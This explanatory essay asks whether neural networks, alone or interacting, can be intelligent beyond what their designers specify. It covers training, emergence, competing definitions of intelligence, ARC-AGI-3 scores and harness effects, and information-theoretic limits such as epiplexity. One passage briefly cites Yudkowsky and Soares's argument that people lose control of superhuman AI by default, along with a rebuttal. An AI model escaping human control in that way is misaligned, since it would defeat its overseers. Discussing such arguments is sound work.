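# Whether interacting neural networks can produce genuine intelligence beyond what their designers specify

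## The question, and what designers do and do not specify

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its designers write a program that adjusts the weights until the function does some task well, rather than working out the weights themselves. The finished weights determine which word a chatbot produces next or which move a Go program plays. Networks therefore do many things that nobody wrote down as a rule, and some that nobody expected. Engineers also combine networks by training them against each other or by letting finished ones exchange messages and divide up work. Whether such a group can be intelligent beyond what its designers specified depends partly on the facts and partly on what "specified" and "beyond" mean.

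### How a network gets its weights

A neuron, the smallest working part of a network, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, so the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next.

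To train a network, the designers write a formula, called the loss, that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

In a network with a single weight, the output is the input times that weight. One such network starts with a weight of 0.5 and is trained on a single example, in which the input is 2 and the wanted output is 3. Its first output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so if the loss is the squared error, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising the weight will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9, which gives an output of 1.8 and a loss of 1.44. Another round brings the weight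 to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.52, and further rounds move the weight towards 1.5, where the loss is zero.

Nobody typed in 1.5, but whoever picked the example and the loss determined that value about as firmly as if they had. A large model has billions of weights, and the slope calculation has to run backwards through all the layers, but training adjusts each weight by much the same rule. Aguirre (2025), in *Need-to-knows about AI neural networks*, describes the resulting weights as "crafted", or perhaps "grown" or "found".

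People can easily underrate how much designers specify. Amodei (2025), who heads Anthropic, which builds large language models, lists three of their choices in *The Urgency of Interpretability*: the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. The architecture is usually some variant of the transformer, which a handful of people at Google devised. Designers also decide how to split text into units. University of Illinois course notes treat this as a human decision, for example whether "such" and "Such" are the same word. Designers set the step size, the number of layers and when to stop training. After the first round of training, they usually run another in which people reward the answers they like. All of these choices, along with any instructions the finished model receives, make up the specification. Training sets the weights, and what a network does because of its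 weights is learned behaviour.

CBS News (2023) reports in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* that engineers at a Google laboratory in London had robots learn football without programming them to play it. The engineers specified that the robots should score, and the robots learned how.

Training data blurs the line between what designers specify and what they do not. Designers choose the data in bulk and nobody reads it all, so a chatbot's specification includes a great deal of text that its designers selected without knowing what was in it.

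### The claim that AI systems are "grown"

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, objects to calling them computer programs. He said in an interview for the prize (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024) that people write a program that makes a simulated network learn, and the network then extracts its structure from data: "It's not something that anybody programmed." When a CBS News interviewer said that people had designed these systems, he answered that they had designed the learning algorithm, which was a bit like designing the principle of evolution.

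Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the idea its best-known form in the chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online supplement, they grant that AI researchers write readable code, but they say this code adjusts the numbers that make up the AI. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, because they would not otherwise have put the number there.

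These people agree on the basic fact, which seems hard to deny, but disagree about what follows from it. Hinton compares the job to raising a child. Reward and punishment help, but a child learns mainly from the behaviour it is shown, so he wants developers to choose training data much more carefully. He remarked that they currently include the diaries of serial killers. Amodei wants better tools for looking inside finished networks. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers who do not understand what they grow have far less power to shape it. This is one step in an argument that, as AI Frontiers (2025) summarises it, concludes that people lose control of superhuman AI by default. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies rather than evidence.

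Describing neural networks as "grown" is an analogy. A farmer who cannot explain the biochemistry of wheat can still grow the variety he chose. Similarly, not understanding a network's internals limits some kinds of control over it but not others. The extent of those limits has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the analogy.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The dispute is older than neural networks. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of Luigi Menabrea's memoir on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. In her notes, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing (1950) discussed this as one of the standard objections to the idea that machines could think.

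Turing replied that Lovelace was describing the evidence she had, which gave her no reason to expect a machine that learns. He also wrote that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had been hasty in calculating what they would do. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us rests on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to, which is to assume that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

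That is a good reply to the claim that machines never surprise anybody, but a weaker one to Lovelace, because an onlooker may be unable to predict a program's behaviour even when its designer has specified all of it. Turing had himself set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

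Turing's stronger argument comes later in the paper, where he proposes to build a "child machine" and educate it. He saw that this looks paradoxical, because if a machine's rules completely describe how it will react to anything, learning should not be able to change them. His solution was that learning changes a different set of rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity", while the original rules stay fixed. Gradient descent fits this description well, since the update rule stays the same while the weights change. Turing expected that the machine's teacher would often be very largely ignorant of what went on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

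He also noticed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number the teacher gives. Any further information the pupil ends up with must have come from somewhere else.

So Lovelace is right in the sense that a computer training a network carries out its orders exactly. But she wrote "whatever we *know how* to order", and the designers of a language model know how to order its training without knowing how to write out, rule by rule, a program that holds a conversation. Turing thought her view strange for this reason.

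### If nobody designed it, where did it come from?

Wright (2026) goes further in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, concluding that AI is a technology that "in certain important senses, designs itself". He points out that language models begin training with nothing like a dictionary and end up handling the meanings of words skillfully. He also cites the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who gave models classic test questions on working out what another person believes or feels. GPT-3, from 2020, answered 40% correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%. Wright says no human designed that ability into them.

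Even if the scores mean what they seem to mean, they do not show that the networks designed the ability themselves, because an ability that nobody designed can have other sources. The most obvious is the data. Novels, letters and forum posts are full of accounts of what other people believe and feel, and a network that predicts such text well has every opportunity to pick up the pattern. For the football robots, the environment is another source, since the way a ball rolls shapes what they learn.

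Chance also affects what a network learns. Suppose the one-weight network had a second input and a second weight, so that it multiplied each input by its own weight and added the results. If it were trained only on a case where both inputs are 2 and the target output is 3, any two weights that add up to 1.5 would give zero loss. Gradient descent moves both weights by equal amounts, so a network that starts with weights 0.5 and 0 ends with 1 and 0.5, while one that starts with 0 and 0.5 ends with 0.5 and 1. The two networks give the same output on the training example, but on the inputs 2 and 0, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 1. No designer chose that difference and no example in the data accounts for it, but it would be odd to credit the networks with it. It comes from the starting weights, which in practice designers draw at random.

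Turing similarly divided the influences on the adult human mind into three: its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. He also asked whether anyone could be certain that their own "original work" had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. Requiring a machine's intelligence to be independent of its initial state, teaching and surroundings would set a standard that people do not meet.

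### Three meanings of "beyond"

A network or group of networks can go beyond its designers' specifications in three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A network can go beyond its written specification by doing something no designer stated as a rule or instruction. Every trained network does this, including the one-weight network, whose code and data don't contain the number 1.5.

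A network can go beyond its training data by doing something the data contain no example of. This is harder to show, because one has to know what is in the data. Aguirre writes that GPT-4 was trained only to generate text accurately but developed many capabilities its trainers neither predicted nor intended. His explanation is that the data contained the products of many tasks, so predicting them well meant learning the tasks. On that account, the capabilities go beyond the written specification but not beyond the data. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AIs can already surpass their training data or do without human data altogether. A program that learns a board game purely by playing copies of itself has no human games to imitate, although its designers still supply the rules and define what counts as winning.

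Finally, a group can outperform the best single network in it. Suppose three networks each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). A designer wrote the voting rule, and the gain follows from arithmetic. A fair test would let a single network use as much computation as the three together.

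This last sense needs interaction, or at least combination, and networks can interact in two ways. During training, they can change each other's weights, because each learns partly from the other's behaviour. The standard case is self-play, where a network learns from games or tasks set by copies of itself or by itself in another role. In the small example, the target output would come from another network whose weights are also changing, rather than being a 3 that a designer picked. The designers therefore specify the process that generates the training data, but not the data itself. At run time, finished networks exchange messages while their weights stay fixed. In the example, the weight stays at 1.5 and only the inputs change. Most current groups of agents (models that take actions in a loop, such as sending messages or using tools) work this way, so anything such a group gains must come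 from the messages its members exchange and from how somebody organised them.

### Emergence

People usually call a property emergent when a group has it but its members don't. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis gave a standard example, the snowflake. Its intricate symmetry follows from the rules by which water molecules interact, though the connection is far from obvious.

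In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes strong from weak emergence. A high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. The outputs of neural networks cannot be strongly emergent, because anyone who has the weights, the inputs and any random numbers the program draws can compute the output by running it. The same is true of a group of networks, as long as one also records what comes in from outside. Their outputs could be weakly emergent, but what counts as unexpected depends on the observer. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a stricter standard. They require a new higher-level property that a description with fewer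 variables can capture in place of the detailed mechanism. They also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they see as using those capabilities ever more efficiently and quickly to solve problems.

Hillis thought the idea of emergent intelligence was seductive because, if it were right, people who do not understand thinking could still build a thinking machine by connecting enough artificial neurons and waiting. He objected that the concept does not explain how to build such a system or why it would work. The same objection applies to networks of networks. If ten models together solve a problem that none of them solves alone, calling the success emergent does not identify which message, division of labour or change of weights made the difference.

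## What would count as genuine intelligence

The one-weight network goes beyond its written specification, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence needs a separate criterion. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several that conflict. Applying each one to a program that plays chess better than any human but can do nothing else can show where they disagree. Such programs have existed for decades.

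### Turing's test and Block's lookup table

Turing suggested judging machines by their behaviour, using a test he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting this right after five minutes. The interrogator can raise any subject, and in Turing's sample exchange asks for a sonnet, the answer to a sum and a move in a chess endgame. The chess system would fail the test because it could supply only the chess move.

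Failing the Turing test is weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence, because passing requires it to resemble a person. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. He accepted that a machine might do something worth calling thinking that was very different from what people do, and argued only that this wouldn't matter if a machine could pass the test.

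The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that passing the Turing test doesn't prove intelligence. He imagined programmers who list every typed conversation that fits into an hour and keep the ones in which the machine's side makes sense. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way and sends the next line. It would pass, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence it showed belonged to the programmers. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

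Nobody could build Block's machine. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 characters, or about 10¹⁴³, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, but for real systems the numbers support Turing's position. A network that fits on a few computers and keeps up a conversation for an hour cannot have stored every possible conversation, so it must produce its replies in some other way.

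In chess, part of the lookup table exists. Programmers have calculated the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that consults those tables plays such endings better than any grandmaster. Another program might find the same moves by calculation or learned judgement. Their games would look the same, so we can answer Block's question only by examining how each program chooses its moves.

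### Performance in every possible environment

Chess is one task, and one response to narrow systems is to define intelligence over all tasks at once. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ

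Here π is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment μ is any world that a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32 and one with a 15-bit program has a weight of 1/32,768, so full reward in the first counts as much as full reward in 1,024 environments like the second.

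The chess system scores almost nothing. If the shortest program for the rules and an opponent were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the total. But medicine and law would add even less if simulating them took longer programs, so an agent's score depends overwhelmingly on how it does in very simple worlds. Program length also depends on the programming language, and chess would have a much larger weight in a language with a built-in command for it.

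Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Legg and Hutter also thought a definition should ideally work as a test, but no program can calculate K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness acknowledge that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to build a test from it.

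The formula has a larger gap for a question about designers, because it doesn't account for where an agent's ability came from. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical learner that Hutter defined completely in mathematical terms and that no real computer could run. So by this criterion, a system can be as intelligent as possible without going beyond what its designer specified.

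### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given the knowledge built into it, the experience it has had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. The origin of an ability is therefore part of the definition. Skill is only the output of this process, and he argues that a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still generalise hardly at all.

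Suppose two chess programs play equally well. One has a library of openings that grandmasters chose and has played 100 million practice games, while the other started with only the rules and needed 500 games. On Chollet's measure, the second learned chess far more efficiently, but neither shows much general intelligence, because one game is a narrow range of tasks.

The answer also depends on whether one is assessing a trained network or the procedure that trained it. A finished chess network with fixed weights acquires no new skills. Its training procedure might, as AlphaZero's did in learning Go and shogi as well as chess. But designers wrote that procedure, so they specified the part of the system that learns more completely than any other part.

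Chollet also asks for tasks that are new to the developer as well as to the system. A developer who knows the task in advance can work out a solution and build it in, and the system's success then measures the developer's intelligence. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle problems that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. Of all these criteria, this one comes closest to testing whether a system is intelligent beyond what its designers specified. It also applies to groups of networks, since engineers who know the task can write the solution into the members' roles and instructions.

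The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. That doubt seems right, though a measure can be useful without capturing the whole concept. A bigger problem is that nobody has a common unit for comparing a language model's built-in knowledge with a person's, and training data drawn from much of the internet describes most tasks a tester is likely to think of.

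### More with less

Krakauer and colleagues, who distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, also care about economy, but they look for it in how a system represents problems. They consider a calculator capable but unintelligent because it contains efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic but cannot draw analogies between them or adapt one into something new. A gifted mathematician may be bad at arithmetic but explains more and more with a modest set of ideas. Physicists do the same when they use the inverse square law for gravity, electrostatics and sound. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", and adding a separate method for each new problem "more with more".

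They support the distinction with an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings of arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of brain activity that let them infer which set applied. People could also form the pattern within minutes when somebody explained the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of reorganisation in a language model.

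By their standard, the chess system is a very good calculator. If its network had formed a compact way of representing positions and used it to choose moves, that would be an emergent capability but not emergent intelligence, because the system could not adapt the representation to anything else.

In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) replies that this standard would exclude most human thinking. He cites a study by Gick and Holyoak in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the surrounding tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had already read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army among several roads, but in one version of the experiment only 3 of 15 found the solution.

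Some of Kilov's best evidence comes from chess. Experts remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, but most of that advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played in a tournament where each player had a computer to help with tactics. He drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier. Kilov infers that much of Kasparov's dominance had come from recognising patterns and calculating quickly, and argues that it would be absurd not to call this intelligent. He thinks a general intelligence could be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of specialised modules, including the chess system, and no unifying principles.

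Kilov shows that skills transfer less than people imagine, but not that people lack a general ability to acquire them. A chess master who cannot remember random positions still learned to read, cook and hold a conversation. The tumour study also gives Krakauer and colleagues some support. Few people noticed the analogy unprompted, but after a one-sentence instruction to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment and 76% found at least part of the solution in another.

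If Kilov is right, a group of networks could be generally intelligent even if each member was narrow. But engineers might have chosen every specialism, trained a module for each, and written the rule that sends each problem to the right module. Such a group would outperform its best member over the full range of tasks because its designers had planned for it to do so.

### Searle's demand for understanding

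John Searle's objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) applies however well a system performs. He imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for responding to Chinese symbols. He follows the rules so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing he lacks in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. By the same argument, the chess system does not understand the symbols it manipulates, even though chess players do.

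One standard reply is that Searle is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, but he thought this would only supply more symbols. Another suggestion was that a program could simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that it would copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding. His critics point out that people rely on behaviour to judge whether others understand.

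The first of these replies matters for groups of networks because, if it is right, a whole can understand something that none of its parts understands. But it gives no reason to think that any particular group has such understanding. Searle's argument applies to every possible program, so no experiment on neural networks could satisfy him or prove him wrong.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has built tests based on his criterion. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest, a set of 135 small games that come with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, takes one action at a time and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the foundation keeps 110 of them private so that developers cannot prepare for them individually.

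The score on each level is the square of the ratio of a human player's number of actions to the model's, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished, which is why it reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

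When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so its figures are not comparable with the 62.7%.

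### What the designers contributed to the score

Astra's two scores came from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a game. A harness shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the game's history it receives. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets long. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter harness.

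OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With OpenAI's own settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

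Designers can contribute far more than memory. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on all the public games, to show that scores on those games mean little. It works like Block's lookup table. Other harnesses contain strategies that people devised. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model scored 0.0% on another game with or without it, because the engineers' solution to one kind of game had not taught the model to solve others.

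ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter harness as containing no strategies for the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization", but for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize describes a difference in how the two harnesses handle memory. Engineers still specified that memory system, and it accounts for 37 percentage points. The Standard score is therefore closer to what Astra's learned weights can do with little help, while the higher score reflects the weights and the memory system together. Neither is the true score, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, and removing it takes away something they learned to rely on.

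ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness whose designers gave it a place to run programs but left it to write them. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols.

Training is harder to check than a harness. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier benchmark in the series, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of material from the benchmark. It also warned that developers could generate millions of similar puzzles for a model to practise on. It deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, but developers have known the format since March, and OpenAI's engineers were studying their models' play by July. So Astra's result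 is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence that it can handle kinds of problem its developers had never seen.

Still, with the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need substantially more exploration than people, even when they solved a game. But action counts measure only experience within the game and exclude what a model learned in training. Astra's run also cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each, while human testers received roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

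Astra also wrote itself notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. This looks closer than a calculator does to the economy that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. They would want to know whether the network also uses a similarly compact representation internally, which the notes cannot establish.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might look back on the model as marking the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, whose post Chollet reviewed before publication, called the result meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It noted that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize also tests models through their providers' interfaces and cannot see what runs behind them, so it is impossible to tell from the scores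 alone whether one network or several produced them.

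## Theory: whether computation can add what the specification lacks

A mathematical form of Lovelace's objection appears to answer the question without any testing. The argument is that a computer only transforms what people give it, and that transforming something cannot add information to it. Everything in a trained network would then have been in its specification already, and networks that train against each other would only exchange that information. Two correct theorems seem to support this argument.

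### The data processing inequality

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. A fair coin toss that nobody has seen carries one bit of uncertainty, and two tosses carry two. The mutual information between X and W, written I(X; W), is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about W.

Suppose W is the result of two tosses and X is a note that records only the first, so I(X; W) is one bit. Someone who has the note but never saw the coins can copy it, encrypt it or feed it to a neural network. Call the result Y. The data processing inequality is

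I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

so Y carries at most one bit about the tosses. This holds for any processing, including processing with random steps, as long as nothing else about W gets in along the way.

The limit applies to neural networks. A network that trains only by playing chess against itself will never learn the population of Norway, no matter how long it plays or how many copies of itself it plays against.

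But the inequality concerns facts that are uncertain to begin with. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, so in Shannon's theory it counts as already known and has no uncertainty. The mutual information between that move and anything else is therefore zero before and after training, and the inequality does not stop a program from finding the move.

### The shortest program for a set of weights

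Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter used to weight their environments, needs no probabilities and applies directly to a network's weights. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

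If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Joining the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f gives a program that prints f(x). The constant c is the length of the extra code needed to join them.

Now take a network that learned by self-play. Let r be the rules of the game and t the training program, which includes the architecture and the number of training steps. Let s be the seed, the number from which the computer generates all its "random" choices. Anyone who has these three can run the training again and get the same weights w, bit for bit. Therefore

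K(w) ≤ |r| + |t| + |s| + c

where the bars mean length. If the rules take 500 bytes, the training program 100,000 and the seed 8, the complexity of the weights is at most 100,508 bytes plus a constant. A network with 20 million weights of four bytes each takes up 80 million bytes, about 800 times as much. Making the network ten times larger means changing a number or two in the training program, which hardly affects the bound.

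The seed has to cover all the randomness. If machines working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order, reproducing the weights also requires a record of that order. The record might be long, but it would contain nothing about chess. For a network that learns from human text, the bound must also include the text, which makes it very loose.

The same bound applies to the combined weights of networks that train against each other, whether there are two or a thousand, because one program can run them all. By this measure, interaction between networks inside a closed computation adds nothing.

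### The AlphaZero puzzle

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and games against itself, and became better than any human. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask where the information in its weights came from. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm has a short description, but AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of weights. It has learned how much pieces are worth in different positions, which openings work and how to plan an attack. Both theorems seem to imply that it learned next to nothing, and Finzi and colleagues think this plainly misses something.

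The number of weights exaggerates the puzzle, since much shorter descriptions of a trained network usually exist. One version of the puzzle, though, does not depend on size. Perfect chess also has a program short enough to write on a page, called minimax. It searches every legal move, every reply and every reply to that, until all possible games have ended, and then picks the move whose worst outcome is best. But its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board.

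With unlimited computing power, a page of code could play perfectly, and AlphaZero's weights would be useless. The weights are valuable because nobody has that much computing power. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose measuring information relative to an observer, a person or program that must make predictions with limited computation.

### Epiplexity

The idea comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no reasonably fast program can tell from coin tosses. If the seed is 256 bits long and the output is a million bits, the output contains at most 256 bits of Shannon uncertainty. An observer with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, but one with limited computing power has to treat almost all of the million bits as random. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that secure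 generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. So a computation with no outside input can increase the amount of randomness in the data for a limited observer.

Randomness is not knowledge, though, so they need a way to separate the two. They set a time limit T and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible datasets X within that time. From these they choose the program that minimises

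|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of extra bits needed to record the data given the program. For instance, if the program gives an outcome a probability of 1/8, recording that outcome takes three bits. The length of the winning program is the data's *epiplexity* (short for epistemic complexity), and the second term is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity therefore measures how much structure an observer can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random to that observer.

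A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 10,000 times. A program that treats the coin as fair might be 50 bits long. Encoding the tosses then takes one bit each, for a total of 10,050 bits. A program that includes the 90% might be 70 bits long, but each toss then takes only about 0.469 bits, for a total of 4,760. The extra 20 bits of program save more than 5,000 bits in encoding the tosses. If no program gives a lower total, the epiplexity is 70 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 4,690 bits.

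A string that repeats 01 forever has low entropy and low epiplexity. Fair coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every string the same probability. In an example from Finzi and colleagues, pictures of animals have a good deal of learnable structure, and shuffling their pixels removes essentially all of it.

The time limit matters when a better program exists but takes too long. A program that tried every seed of a pseudorandom generator would cut the second term for the generator's output from a million bits to 256. But it would never finish, so the time limit excludes it and the output counts as noise.

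### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search only neural networks and estimate from the training run how much structure each network has absorbed. The loss can be measured as the number of bits needed to record an example, given what the network currently predicts. They subtract the finished network's loss from the loss at each training step and add up the differences. On a graph, this total is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

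Suppose the losses on five successive examples are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits, and the finished network needs 4 bits for each. The estimate is 6 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13 bits. If the data were random, the loss would stay at 10 and the estimate would be zero. If the data followed a trivial pattern, the loss would fall at once and stay low, so the estimate would be small however long training lasted. A large estimate requires a loss that keeps falling for a long time.

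Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not give an upper bound, and it does not guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. They also use a stricter method, in which a teacher network generates the examples that a student network learns from. They count the bits needed to convey each example to the student, given what the student already predicts. This produces an actual program with a known running time, but the method is usually 2 to 10 times slower than the first.

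The simpler method typically gives figures several times higher than the stricter one, though the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the number of bits. Both methods depend on the kind of network and the settings that the researchers tried, so somebody might still find a better program. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) also notes that neither method provides a signal that is easy to compute from each batch of data and that gradient descent could follow directly, so designers cannot simply make epiplexity the training objective.

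### Three one-line rules

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, which are among the simplest programs, to test whether computation creates structure. Each automaton is a row of cells, each with a value of 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

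The researchers compared three cellular automaton rules. Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Under rule 30, it takes its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1. For each rule, they trained language models to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

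Rule 15 produced little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. If the row wraps around at the ends, each step shifts it one place to the right and flips every cell. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, leaving the original row shifted by 48 places. The models learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output had maximum time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. On rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling as the researchers used more computation, so the output had high epiplexity and some randomness.

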